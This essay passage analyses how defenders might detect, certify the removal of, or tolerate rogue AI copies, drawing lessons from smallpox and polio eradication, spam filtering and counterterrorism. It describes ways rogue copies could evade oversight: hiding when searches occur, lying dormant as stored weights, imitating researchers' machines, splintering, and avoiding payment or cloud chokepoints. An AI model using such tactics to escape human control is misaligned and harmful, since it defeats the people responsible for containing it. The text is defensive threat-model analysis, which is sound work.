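Rogue AI would create the same difficulty, because many legitimate agents run on the same models and researchers would run their own test copies. Kanich and colleagues also warn that criminals could make some of their machines behave oddly so that researchers would mistake them for other researchers' machines and exclude them from the count. Stone-Gross and colleagues did exclude 114 machines that they took to be other researchers'. A capable rogue agent might think of imitating researchers without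 human help.

The people who publish counts may also benefit from large ones. eWeek's *Botnet sizes exaggerated to gain more funding for defenses* reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency found strong incentives to exaggerate.

### How long a silence has to last

Suppose one copy survives and defenders have a 2% chance of detecting it each week. The chance that they miss it for a whole year is 0.98^52, or about 35%. They would have to search for 149 weeks, nearly three years, to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

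| Weekly chance of detecting a surviving copy | Chance of a silent year | Search needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 29 weeks |
| 5% | 7% | 59 weeks |
| 2% | 35% | 149 weeks |
| 1% | 59% | 299 weeks |
| 0.1% | 95% | About 57 years |
| 0 (dormant copy) | 100% | No search is long enough |

The last row applies to a copy that exists only as a stored file, because a search for running copies cannot find it.

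The 95% is the chance that defenders would have found a copy if one had survived. The chance that no copy survives also depends on how likely a survivor was in the first place. If defenders were 50% confident that the copies were gone when the search began, they would be 74% confident after a year without finding one and 95% confident after 149 weeks. If they had started at 10% confidence, because earlier sweeps had kept missing copies, they would reach only 69% after 149 weeks.

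Finding nothing is much better evidence against a large population than against a small one. If ten copies survived and defenders had an independent 2% chance of finding each one every week, the chance of finding none in a year would be less than 1 in 30,000. Defenders would therefore probably detect a rogue population that kept growing, but they might miss one or two copies that stayed put.

### Certifying the end of smallpox

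WHO had to show that smallpox was gone before it could persuade every country to stop vaccinating. According to *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, a country with an active search program had to go at least two years without a case. The period was arbitrary but turned out to be long enough. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers found outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought they had stopped transmission, but no hidden outbreak anywhere lasted close to two years.

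Weaker surveillance could be enough to certify eradication if more time had passed since the last case. Western Africa had largely stopped its special searches for smallpox by the time a commission visited in 1976, but its last case had been six years earlier. Local health staff had noticed outbreaks of other serious diseases, such as Lassa fever, within six months, so they would probably have noticed smallpox too. A chain of infections that lasted for years would also have caused many hundreds of visible cases.

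Teams of outside experts checked each country's evidence. They could not search a whole country themselves, so they mostly judged how well the national staff had searched. The first commission, for South America, did this poorly. It examined the records superficially, and its chairman was a senior health official from Brazil, the main country under review.

WHO asked Australia and Malaysia to nominate members of the commission for Indonesia, because an undetected outbreak would threaten those neighbors most. Both members arrived skeptical. One had heard rumors of cases in Sumatra, and the other was almost sure there were cases in Jakarta's slums. The government let the commission go anywhere and question anyone, and it eventually certified the country free of the disease.

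The program also used facial scars to check the searchers' work. Severe smallpox often scarred the face for life, so a survey of children up to age 15 should have found some who had caught the disease before it disappeared. A team that found no scars had probably not looked carefully. The age of the youngest scarred child also showed roughly when the last outbreak had occurred.

In India in 1977, according to Breman, national teams found smallpox scars on none of 271,897 preschool children and 38 of 224,297 school-age children. The international commission found scars on 18 of 26,665 schoolchildren, a rate four times as high. The commission may have visited places where smallpox had been more common, or the national teams may have missed some scars. But the commission also found no scarred preschool children, which mattered more because only scars in that age group would have shown that the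 disease had spread recently.

WHO certified only that people had stopped catching smallpox from one another. It left laboratory stocks out of the definition because nobody could check every freezer in the world. The 1978 laboratory outbreak in Birmingham therefore did not undo eradication, and WHO treated it like a case imported from abroad.

### Silent polio in Nigeria

A lack of cases is weaker evidence that polio is gone, because the virus paralyzes only about one infected person in 200. Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, simulated its spread in a population of 200,000. After two years without a paralyzed patient, there could still be a 38% chance that the virus was circulating. It took more than three years to be 95% certain that the virus was gone, and even after five years a 0.1% to 1% chance remained that it was not.

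*Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication* (Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson, 2019) reports that simulations helped lead the polio program to require at least three years without a case. But the simulations assumed that doctors would report every paralyzed patient.

Gaps in surveillance can hide an infection, as happened with polio in Nigeria. After July 2014, nobody found wild polio there for 23 months. In October 2015, *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* estimated a 91% chance that the virus was gone from Kano, the state with the latest case. In July 2016 the virus turned up in another state, Borno. It was distantly related to a virus last seen in the region in 2013, so it had probably been spreading there unnoticed while fighting kept health workers out. Surveillance had looked excellent by the usual measures. Most districts were reporting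 paralysis from other causes at ten or more times the target rate, which suggested that they would notice polio too.

In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) later calculated how much confidence those 23 months had justified. They multiplied the probabilities of each step needed to detect an infection through a patient: the infected person becomes paralyzed and sees a doctor, the doctor collects good stool samples, and the laboratory finds the virus. They did the same for sewage testing, which covered only about 3% of the average district's population.

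Together, the two methods had a 5% to 9% chance per month of detecting the virus if it was infecting one child in 100,000 in at least one district. Starting from even odds that the virus had gone, the model gave an 85% chance that it had. The simple calculation from the previous section gives nearly the same answer. With a 7% chance of detection each month, a surviving virus has a 19% chance of escaping detection for 23 months, so even odds that it had gone become an 84% chance.

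An 85% chance is consistent with what happened in Borno. The model's estimate was 98% when Nigeria officially became free of wild polio in August 2020, and the virus has not been found there since. But the result depends heavily on what level of infection counts as absence. When Nightingale and colleagues set that level at one child in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000, the model already gave a very high probability of absence by mid-2015, a year before the virus reappeared. Such a threshold would be even harder to justify for rogue AI, because a single overlooked copy could start a new population.

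Isolated groups make the wait longer. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues modeled a poorly vaccinated group with no contact with the rest of the country, in which health workers detected only 10% of polio cases. It took almost six years without a detected case to reach 95% confidence that the virus was gone. In their model, the virus could not last more than five years in an isolated population of 4,000 or fewer, because it ran out of people to infect. A rogue copy on an isolated computer, by contrast, can run for as long as the machine works.

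### When to stop searching

Since more searching always adds a little confidence, defenders need a way to decide when to stop. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, considered this problem for invasive plants. They thought it "fanciful" to be sure that a plant is gone, because surveyors overlook plants and seeds survive in the soil. They recommended searching until the expected cost of continuing is greater than the expected benefit, rather than until confidence reaches a chosen level such as 95%.

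For example, suppose that searching for rogue copies costs $1 million a week, that a missed copy would eventually do $1 billion of damage, and that each week's search has a 2% chance of finding it. If a copy survives, another week of searching prevents an expected $20 million of damage, so the search is worth its cost as long as the chance of a survivor is above 5%. If that chance starts at 50%, defenders should stop after nearly three years of finding nothing. If the damage would be $10 billion, they should continue for about five years.

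*Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* points out that the inputs are hard to estimate, and uses the pattern of past sightings instead. Six months without a sighting is much stronger evidence that the plant is gone if people used to see it every week than if they saw it once a year. This method would also be useful for rogue AI, but only if the copies had not changed their behavior in the meantime.

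A decision to stop searching doesn't always mean the threat has probably gone. If the weekly chance of detection were close to zero, defenders following the rule would stop immediately, because more searching would achieve almost nothing. They might then do better to spend the money on a different kind of search or on hardening the systems that a surviving copy would attack.

### Copies that notice the search

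All of these calculations assume that the target doesn't react. Suppose defenders believe they have a 2% chance per week of finding a surviving copy, but the copy notices nine out of ten searches and hides until they are over. The real chance is then 0.2% per week. After 149 weeks without a detection, the defenders would think they'd had a 95% chance of finding the copy, but the real chance would have been 26%.

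A copy that stays idle to avoid detection isn't earning money, breaking into other machines or making new copies, so a constant threat of searches may suppress a population even if defenders never find its last members. But those members could resume their activity once the searches ended. To certify eradication, defenders would have to show that they can safely stop searching, and a lack of activity during a search is poor evidence of that.

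Defenders would need evidence that would reveal a copy even if it behaved well. In a data center, the owner could account for what every GPU is doing and what is loaded into its memory. Even an idle copy that is running takes up many gigabytes of that memory. Network providers' records might show which machines each known copy had contacted, and investigators could follow each lead until it was resolved. These records are more trustworthy than logs on a hijacked machine, which a rogue agent could alter.

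Defenders could also test their searchers, as the smallpox program did with scars. They could plant harmless copies that cannot replicate, without telling the searchers where, and count how many the searchers find. If the searchers found all 50 planted copies, defenders could be 95% confident that a search finds at least 94% of similar copies. It might find a much smaller share of copies that were trying hard to hide, so the test would be most useful if defenders hid the planted copies as cleverly as a rogue AI would.

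### What a certificate could cover

Work on this problem for AI has barely begun. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for responding to AI systems that escape human control. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system may have left dormant clones on other devices, and says defenders should neutralize the threat before they relax emergency measures. But his plan does not cover how to verify that an AI is out of control, a question he calls crucial and very challenging.

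A credible certificate would probably have to be narrow. It might state that no copy of a particular rogue lineage was running in the listed data centers on a given date, and give the measured chance that the search would have found a copy if one had been there. Outside experts would need to be free to inspect any machine in those data centers, and some of them should come from organizations that would suffer if the certificate were wrong. The certificate could not cover household devices unless defenders had a way to inspect them.

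The certificate would also have to exclude stored weights, as WHO excluded laboratory stocks of smallpox. According to Breman, the number of laboratories known to hold the virus had fallen from 76 to six by May 1980, but nobody could list all the holders of a popular open-weight model. Defenders could at most certify elimination from the places they had searched.

A certificate that rogue AI is gone would also need an expiry date, because somebody could start a new copy the next day. The polio model for Nigeria includes a chance of about one in a thousand each month that the virus returns from abroad. Because of this, after many months without a detection, the remaining doubt that the virus is gone levels off at about 1%, which is roughly the monthly chance of return divided by the monthly chance of detection.

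The limit could be much worse for rogue AI. Suppose that each week there is a 0.5% chance that a new copy starts running unnoticed and a 2% chance of detecting any copy that is running. However long defenders went without detecting a copy, they could never be more than about 75% confident that the network was clean. If they raised the weekly chance of detection to 20%, they could reach 98%.

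## Spam filtering: living with an automated threat

If defenders can never be sure that a network is clean, they may have to live with some rogue AI. People have more experience of living with spam than with any other automated threat. Programs send it in enormous quantities, nobody expects to end it, and most people hardly notice it. According to Kaspersky (2026), spam made up 44.99% of the world's email in 2025. eWeek reported that the security firm MessageLabs put the share at about 76% in early 2009, though different firms' counts aren't strictly comparable. Samaa TV's *Hackers are using AI to supercharge email attacks worldwide* gives a lower recent figure of one in three of the 3.1 billion emails that researchers analyzed in January 2026.

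Very little spam reaches readers. Google has said for years that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That is the company's own figure, but an older outside test also found that little spam got through. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) arranged for a botnet to send its spam to test accounts as well. Out of every 100,000 pharmacy advertisements, about seven reached the inbox at Gmail, two at Yahoo and none at Hotmail.

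### The layers of a filter

The cheapest checks come first. Before a mail server accepts a message, it can look up the sending machine on a blocklist, a list of internet addresses that have recently sent spam. One blocklist that Kanich and colleagues monitored held 4 to 6 million addresses at a time. Servers can also refuse mail to people who don't exist. At a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, early checks like these removed 32% to 56% of spam before any software examined the text, according to Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*

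Authentication deals with forged senders. The owner of a domain can publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, add a cryptographic signature to each message, and tell receivers what to do with mail that fails these tests. Gmail and Yahoo have required all three from bulk senders since 2024. Authentication lets providers hold each domain responsible for what it sends, but it doesn't prove that anyone wants the message, since a spammer can buy a domain for a dollar and sign mail from it.

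A classifier then estimates from the content whether the message is spam. Finally, users report spam that the other layers missed. Providers use those reports to retrain the classifier and lower the sender's reputation, so reports from the first recipients of a new spam campaign help protect everyone else.

### Graham's rule on one message

The programmer Paul Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, popularized a simple kind of classifier. He had spent six months writing rules by hand. Blocking every email that contained the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, but it also blocked 1.2% of his legitimate mail, and stricter rules blocked more. He then let a program count words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones. For each word, it calculated

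p = s / (s + 2g)

where s is the number of times the word occurs per spam message and g the number of times it occurs per ordinary message. A word that occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the ordinary mail gets 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01 × 0.5), or 0.91. The factor of 2 makes words look more innocent than they are, because Graham thought losing a real email was about ten times as bad as seeing a spam. He also kept every p between 0.01 and 0.99.

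When a message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose p is furthest from 0.5. It multiplies their values of p to get A, multiplies their values of 1 − p to get B, and calculates the probability of spam as A / (A + B). This follows from Bayes' rule if spam and ordinary mail are equally common and each word is independent evidence.

One of Graham's example messages only just crossed the threshold for spam. Seven of its fifteen words suggested spam: "madam", "promotion" and "republic" at 0.99 each, then "enter", "quality", "investment" and "valuable" at 0.82 to 0.91. The other eight, including "shortest", "sorry" and "very", suggested ordinary mail, at 0.05 to 0.15. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, and odds from independent evidence multiply. The first seven words together give odds of about 2.2 billion to 1 for spam, and the other eight give about 237 million to 1 against.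 Dividing the first by the second leaves odds of 9.3 to 1, or a probability of 0.9027. Graham's threshold was 0.9, so the filter caught the message. With a neutral word in place of "valuable", the odds would have been 2 to 1, and the message would have reached his inbox.

A spammer could try to get through by adding innocent words, but he would have to know which words look innocent to each recipient. One spam got past Graham's filter because it happened to mention programming languages he used and a friend's name, but it would probably have failed with almost anyone else. On his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked nothing legitimate. Modern filters weigh far more evidence than the fifteen words Graham's filter used, but they still combine it into a score and compare that with a threshold.

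### What spam earns and what it costs

Graham expected that good enough filters would stop spammers by making spam unprofitable. Kanich and colleagues tested how close spam was to being unprofitable. They infiltrated the Storm botnet and changed the links in some of the spam it was already sending, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless imitation of the spammer's website. One campaign advertised a pharmacy, and another sent fake postcards to trick people into installing Storm itself.

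| Stage | Pharmacy | Fake postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| People who tried to buy, or ran the program | 28 | 316 |

The pharmacy made one sale for every 12 million emails. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. The researchers had access to only about 1.5% of the botnet, and they estimated that all of Storm could earn about $3.5 million a year from such spam if it never paused. But at the market price of just under $80 per million emails, sending the messages would have cost more than nine times what they earned. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners probably ran the campaign themselves, and that profit margins might be thin enough for new defenses to hurt. They also warned against applying their rates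 to other campaigns.

Three years later, many of the same researchers looked for the weakest point in the spam business. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam and made more than 100 purchases from the shops behind them. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. Spammers could replace a domain name for under a dollar and a thousand hijacked computers in Asia for five to ten dollars, but getting a new merchant account took days or weeks. Many shops switched banks over the next four months, but the researchers saw only one bank they had not already identified. They proposed that American card issuers refuse to pay the banks involved. Owners of drug and software brands later had some success with a similar method. They got merchant accounts closed by making test purchases and complaining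 to the card networks.

Keeping spam down is expensive. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society therefore lost at least $100 for every dollar that spam brought in. They noted that the losses would have been much higher if companies had not invested in filters.

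### The McColo shutdown

In November 2008, spam fell by more than half almost overnight. McColo, a hosting company in California, rented servers to criminals, including the people who controlled six major botnets. The Washington Post showed the evidence to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and on November 11 both cut it off. The computers in the botnets stayed infected but no longer received commands.

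Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, saw about 60% fewer attempts to deliver spam. Other reports of the decline ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures came from places that counted only messages that had already passed its blocklists. Clayton's data support this. They show that the checks requiring the fewest resources were already stopping much of the spam that disappeared at the British provider. Mail to nonexistent addresses there fell from as many as 900,000 messages a day to about 50,000, and the amount of spam that blocklists caught fell by more than the total did.

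When McColo got back online for a few hours through another provider, its botnets began sending spam again. Even without McColo, spam started to rise after two weeks, and by late March 2009 it was back to its old level, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). MessageLabs dated the recovery to February. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that 87% of spam-sending regions temporarily sent less, but the number of known spam sources kept growing. Google's security staff thought that spammers were also reorganizing so that a similar shutdown would not work again.

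Cutting off McColo reduced spam for three to four months, and takedowns of other threats have often brought similar temporary relief. Filters kept working throughout, which is probably why few email users noticed when spam fell or when it returned.

### Spam written by AI

Spammers have adapted to each new defense. Blocklists pushed them from their own servers to botnets, which gave them millions of new IP addresses. Filters that recognized repeated text pushed them to templates that made every message slightly different, and language models now reword messages better than templates did.

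Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) gives the best measurement so far of how much spam AI writes. Researchers from Barracuda, an email security firm, and two American universities trained detectors to recognize AI-written text and ran them on unwanted email from February 2022 to April 2025. They assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they could use those emails to measure how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing. By April 2025, AI was writing 51% of the spam but only 14% of the emails in business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals typically ask somebody in a company to transfer money.

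The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes, and some were reworded versions of one another. They did not put more pressure on readers to act quickly, so the criminals seem to have changed their wording more than their tactics. But the sample contained only emails Barracuda had detected, so it would have missed AI-written ones that got past it.

The evidence for 2026 is weaker. SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security* reports that in December 2025 the security firm Hoxhunt saw a surge in AI-written phishing, emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* reports a similar view from Kaseya. Both firms sell protection against such emails.

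Rewording can get spam past simple filters. SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, misclassified up to 73.7% of spam that researchers had rewritten with a language model. The rewriting cost 0.17 cents per email, or $1,700 per million. At one sale per 12 million emails, a spammer who rewrote every message separately would spend about $20,000 on rewriting to earn $100. Sending each version many times would reduce that cost, and the price of running models keeps falling.

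Personalized emails are a more serious problem. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 people in which a model searched the web for information about each person and used it to write them an email. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing. Generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a model had written them. AI therefore helps criminals by letting them send everyone the kind of tailored message that used to take a person's time.

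So far, AI has not caused an explosion in phishing. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* from APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing websites, counts 3.8 million attacks in 2025, up from 3.76 million in 2024. APWG counted 1.07 million in the second quarter of 2026, 10% more than in the first, and its monthly total for June was the highest since April 2023. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon of Columbia University, who worked on the Barracuda study, isn't worried about AI-generated spam as long as it remains text.

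### Whether rogue AI could be tolerable in the same way

People can live with spam largely because one message does so little harm. A reader who sees one usually loses a second deleting it, so a filter that misses one in a thousand is good enough. Some emails do much more harm. The FBI received about 21,000 complaints of business email compromise in 2024, with losses averaging roughly $130,000. Careful companies therefore have a second person confirm any large payment by phone rather than rely on filters to stop this fraud.

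A single successful attack by a rogue agent could do far more damage than a spam email that gets through a filter. As an invented example, suppose rogue agents attempted 10,000 break-ins a day and defenders stopped 99.9% of them. Ten a day would still succeed, and if one success in a thousand led to a disaster, such as a long power cut, there would be a disaster about every 100 days. A block rate that is excellent for spam might therefore be unacceptable for rogue AI.

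Spam also has to pass through the recipient's mail server, whose owner can hold, examine and refuse it. Graham based his case for filters on this, since spammers can get around other barriers but still have to deliver their message. Rogue agents have no single thing they must deliver to a defender. One might use a stolen password, another might exploit a flaw in a web server, and a third might rent a computer under a false name. Those that support themselves by sending spam or phishing messages would meet the same filters as human criminals, and people could probably tolerate them in much the same way.

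Other rogue agents would only sometimes have to go through a company that could block them. An agent that rents servers has to open an account and pay, so cloud companies and payment firms could block it, much as the three banks could block payments to spammers. But the banks mattered because spammers' customers paid by credit card. A rogue agent could avoid such checks by paying in cryptocurrency or running on hijacked machines.

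Email filtering mistakes are also easy to correct. If the filter blocks a real message, the recipient can usually find it in the spam folder. If it misses a spam message, the recipient can report it, and the message usually doesn't make copies of itself. Storm's postcards were an exception, because each person who fell for one added a machine to the botnet. A missed copy of a rogue AI could also multiply.

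False alarms would also be a bigger problem than they are with spam, because rogue agents would be rare among legitimate ones. Graham's "click" rule caught 79.7% of spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of other mail. In a mailbox that is 45% spam, about 98% of the messages it flagged would be spam. If a cloud company hosted a million legitimate agents and 100 rogue ones, an equally accurate detector would flag about 80 rogue agents and 12,000 legitimate ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. The company could not shut down everything the detector flagged without disrupting thousands of customers, and investigating each case would give the rogue agents time to spread.

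Filter developers also have billions of examples to learn from, and recipients label new ones every day. Defenders against rogue AI would begin with very few examples, and they could not learn from rogue agents that no one had recognized.

Defenders could still put barriers around the most important systems, even though the internet as a whole has none. A bank can delay large transfers until a person approves them, and a power company can keep its control systems off the internet. Such measures would limit the damage from an undetected rogue agent, much as a confirming phone call limits the damage from a fraudulent email. But they protect only the systems whose owners adopt them, and only against the kinds of harm those owners foresaw.

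## Managing threats that cannot be ended: counterterrorism and organized crime

Terrorist groups and gangs fight back against the people trying to stop them, while spammers mostly just adapt to filters. Some governments have decided that they could not eliminate such an enemy and should limit the harm it does. Their record shows what can happen when defenders tolerate an opponent that plans.

### An acceptable level of violence

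In December 1971 Reginald Maudling, the British home secretary, said that the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, might not be completely eliminated but that its violence could be reduced to an acceptable level. The IRA lived among people who partly supported it, so trying to catch every member risked producing new recruits. Northern Ireland's own government, however, said in a 1972 statement reproduced by Alpha History that its objective was to end the violence completely.

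Maudling gave no number for what was acceptable, so nobody could say whether the policy had met its goal. The next year was the deadliest of the conflict. Butcher's *An Acceptable Level of Violence* describes how British governments kept changing their security policies during the 1970s. From the late 1970s the yearly death toll was far below its peak, but it did not approach zero until the two sides negotiated. Suppression lasted more than 25 years, until the 1998 Belfast Agreement settled how Northern Ireland would be governed and what would happen to weapons and prisoners.

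### Mowing the grass

*Mowing the Grass* (2013), by the Israeli strategists Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir, describes how Israel repeatedly applied the same idea to armed groups such as Hamas in Gaza and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Israel assumed that force could not end the conflict. It held back for long periods, then launched a large operation to destroy weapons and other capabilities, hoping to deter the group for a while. When the group had rebuilt, Israel launched another.

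Success meant a weaker enemy and longer quiet between rounds of fighting. Israel fought major rounds in Gaza in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021. The longest gap was the nearly seven years between the last two, and even that was not very quiet. A former night-shift reporter at The Jerusalem Post recalls writing almost the same story about rocket fire week after week in 2019.

On October 7, 2023, Hamas killed 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 200 hostages, according to Crisis Group. Israel then gave up containment and set out to destroy Hamas's military power and its rule over Gaza.

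People still disagree about whether the attack refuted the doctrine. Raphael Cohen of the RAND Corporation argued in the Los Angeles Times (2023) that it had proved the core premise wrong. Elli Lieberman goes further and argues in INSS's *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?* that the earlier rounds never deterred Hamas at all. He calls the pattern an attrition trap. Limited strikes and the Iron Dome missile defense seemed cheaper to Israel than a ground war, but a long contest of endurance favors the weaker side. Lieberman thinks only a ground offensive would have made Israel's threats believable. His historical evidence is mixed. Israel's 1956 campaign deterred Egypt for eleven years, but its much bigger victory in 1967 deterred Egypt only briefly.

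The doctrine may also have made the risk of attacking look acceptable, because an enemy that has been through several limited rounds of fighting can estimate how much damage the next one will do. Gat (2024), in *The Turnaround*, thinks Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, probably expected air strikes and limited ground operations, which he believed Hamas could survive.

Others blame the way Israel carried out its policy. Jones and Pinfold, in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, focus on intelligence. The Middle East Institute's *A multifaceted failure* lists the collapse of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's strategy as only one of four failures, and says he privately admitted that the status quo, including Qatari money for Hamas, served his policies. If Israel had watched the border better and cut off the money, the attack might have been much smaller. Shamir himself,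 in the BESA Center's *The End of Mowing the Grass* (2023), defended the doctrine as sufficient for its time but called for Israel to destroy Hamas's rule in Gaza, while writing that Hamas as a movement is probably impossible to eradicate.

The war that followed supports him on that last point. By October 2024 it had reportedly killed more than 40,000 people in Gaza, including 10,000 to 20,000 militants (Haass, 2024), and more than 700 Israeli soldiers. Yet PISM's *Management through chaos* (February 2026) reports that Hamas still controlled about 45% of the territory and had rebuilt part of its forces. Ynet's *Israel has contained Hamas* puts its strength at about 8,000 fighters and reports that the Israeli army sees several ways to contain it. A commentator at UnHerd expects Israel to go back to "mowing the lawn". Gat had already recommended this in *Caution, The New Concept* (2024), with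 air strikes and raids like those in the West Bank, but many more of them.

The attack refuted the belief that occasional operations capped the harm Hamas could do, but it did not show that eradicating Hamas had been possible. The doctrine's measures of success were also a poor guide to the danger, because a border can be quiet while the enemy is deterred or while it is preparing to attack. Defenders who tolerated a population of rogue AIs and tracked only its current damage would have the same problem.

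### Persistent engagement

U.S. Cyber Command, the part of the American military that conducts hacking operations, adopted a doctrine called persistent engagement in 2018. Under this doctrine, its staff work against foreign hackers all the time, often on networks outside the United States. General Paul Nakasone, who led the command at the time, and Sulmeyer helped shape the policy. They argue that the country cannot safely wait for attacks to arrive.

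U.S. Cyber Command's *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority* argues that constant interference hampers attackers and makes them spend more of their resources on defense. A hacker who has to rebuild his own servers, for example, has less time to break into other people's. Besides limiting what adversaries can do, the command hopes to deter aggression (quoted in C4ISRNET, 2018) by convincing them that attacking isn't worthwhile.

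The Cipher Brief's *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace* describes the result as continuous conflict, with no separate battles to win. This makes success hard to measure. Nobody can count the attacks that friction prevented, and foreign intelligence services don't publish their costs.

The visible record is mixed. Around the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut off the internet access of a Russian company that spread political propaganda. But Russian spies had access to the networks of American government agencies for much of 2020, after getting in through an update to Orion, a widely used network management program made by SolarWinds. Chinese hackers later got into major American phone companies. Persistent engagement did not stop these capable opponents, though it is unclear whether they would have done more without it.

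### How terrorist groups end

Some threats that looked permanent do end. In *How Terrorist Groups End*, Jones and Libicki (2008) studied 648 groups active at some time between 1968 and 2006 and judged the main reason for each ending.

| Situation in 2006 | Groups | Share of the 268 endings |
|---|---|---|
| Turned to politics or other nonviolent means | 114 | 43% |
| Police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members | 107 | 40% |
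| Achieved its goals | 27 | 10% |
| Military force defeated it | 20 | 7% |
| Splintered, and members carried on in other groups | 136 | Not counted |
| Still active | 244 | Not counted |

The percentages cover only groups whose members mostly stopped using terrorism. That suits a study of how terrorism ends, but it makes endings look cleaner than they usually were. Of the 404 groups that ceased to exist, a third splintered, the most common outcome. A rogue AI population could also splinter, with one lineage disappearing under pressure while its surviving copies continued under new names and on new machines.

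Policing worked well against terrorist groups with fewer than 1,000 members but almost never worked against larger ones. Political settlements were most likely when a group wanted something narrow, such as a change of policy, because a government could grant that without giving up power. Policing can also contribute to a settlement, since arrests can convince the remaining members that violence is hopeless. In Italy, the government offered shorter sentences to terrorists who informed on their groups, and 389 had accepted by 1989.

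The figures are less precise than they look, because Jones and Libicki assigned a single main cause to endings that often had several. Their database also covers only international incidents for years before 1998, so it probably misses many groups that attacked only at home.

### Removing leaders

Jones and Libicki did not count the removal of leaders as a separate cause, and two political scientists who studied it reached opposite conclusions. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) found that groups that lost their leaders were no more likely to collapse than groups that did not. Old, large and religious groups were especially likely to survive the loss. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) found that governments fighting insurgents were more likely to win, and won sooner, after killing or capturing a leader.

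Jordan and Johnston disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Governments try hardest to hunt the leaders of strong groups, which might well survive anyway, so Jordan's comparison could make the tactic look worse than it is. Johnston compared successful attempts with failed ones, which is a fairer test of what removing a leader achieves because whether a strike hits its target is often a matter of luck. But governments with better intelligence probably succeed more often and fight better in general. His results also concern insurgencies, which differ from small terrorist cells.

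Jordan later argued that groups survive when they have a bureaucracy that can replace people and a supportive community. Rogue copies would not need a community to supply a successor, because any copy with the same weights could take over. They might still depend on something that only one copy has, such as the key to a cryptocurrency account, or on a shared place to communicate. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident had a new message board about a day after testing resumed.

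Removing leaders can also increase violence. In December 2006 the Mexican government began a campaign to arrest or kill the heads of drug cartels. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón et al., 2015) compared places where leaders were removed with similar places where they were not. After a top leader was arrested or killed, killings rose both among traffickers and among other people. The rise among traffickers came mainly in the first few months, while the rise among other people lasted longer. Removing a lieutenant raised violence only in places on important transport routes. A likely explanation is that deputies fight over the succession, rivals move in, and splinter groups turn to extortion and robbery.

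Rogue copies probably would not fight each other in the same way. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, splitting a team could even help defenders, because each part might be too small to grow. But defenders would have more lineages to track, and the parts might find one another again.

### Focused deterrence in Boston

Boston's Operation Ceasefire, which began in the mid-1990s, shows how police can limit one kind of harm without eliminating the people who cause it. Police, prosecutors, probation officers and researchers found that a small number of young men in gangs accounted for much of the city's youth homicide. Officials called gang members to meetings and warned them that if any member shot someone, the authorities would pursue that member's whole gang for everything they could, including drug sales, unpaid fines and probation violations. Social workers and clergy offered help to those who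 wanted to leave. When a gang ignored the warning, officials carried out the threat and told the other gangs why.

The police wanted shooting to bring worse consequences for a gang than its other activities did, and to give members a reason to restrain one another. They did not promise to end gangs or drug dealing. Youth homicides fell sharply. Killings were falling in many American cities at the time, but the evaluators found a bigger and more sudden drop in Boston than in most of them.

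Many other cities copied the approach. In a 2018 meta-analysis of these programs, Braga, Weisburd and Turchan found a moderate reduction in crime on average. The more rigorous studies found smaller effects, and none of the studies was a randomized trial, so the true effect is probably smaller than the average.

### Whether anyone could deter a rogue AI

Boston's threats worked on people who wanted to stay out of prison, heard the warning and saw the police act on it. These people also had to believe that the police would ease off if the shooting stopped. According to Lieberman, deterrence in general works only if the threat to punish an attack comes with a promise not to punish restraint.

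Defenders trying to eradicate a rogue population could not make that promise. Suppose they shut down 10% of quiet copies each month and 60% of copies that attack hospitals. An attack then adds 50 percentage points to a copy's monthly risk of being shut down, which gives a copy that wants to keep running a strong reason to leave hospitals alone. If defenders improve and shut down 50% of quiet copies each month, an attack adds only 10 points. Getting better at removing every copy therefore weakens the deterrent against attacks. Suppression leaves more room for deterrence, but it requires letting some copies run.

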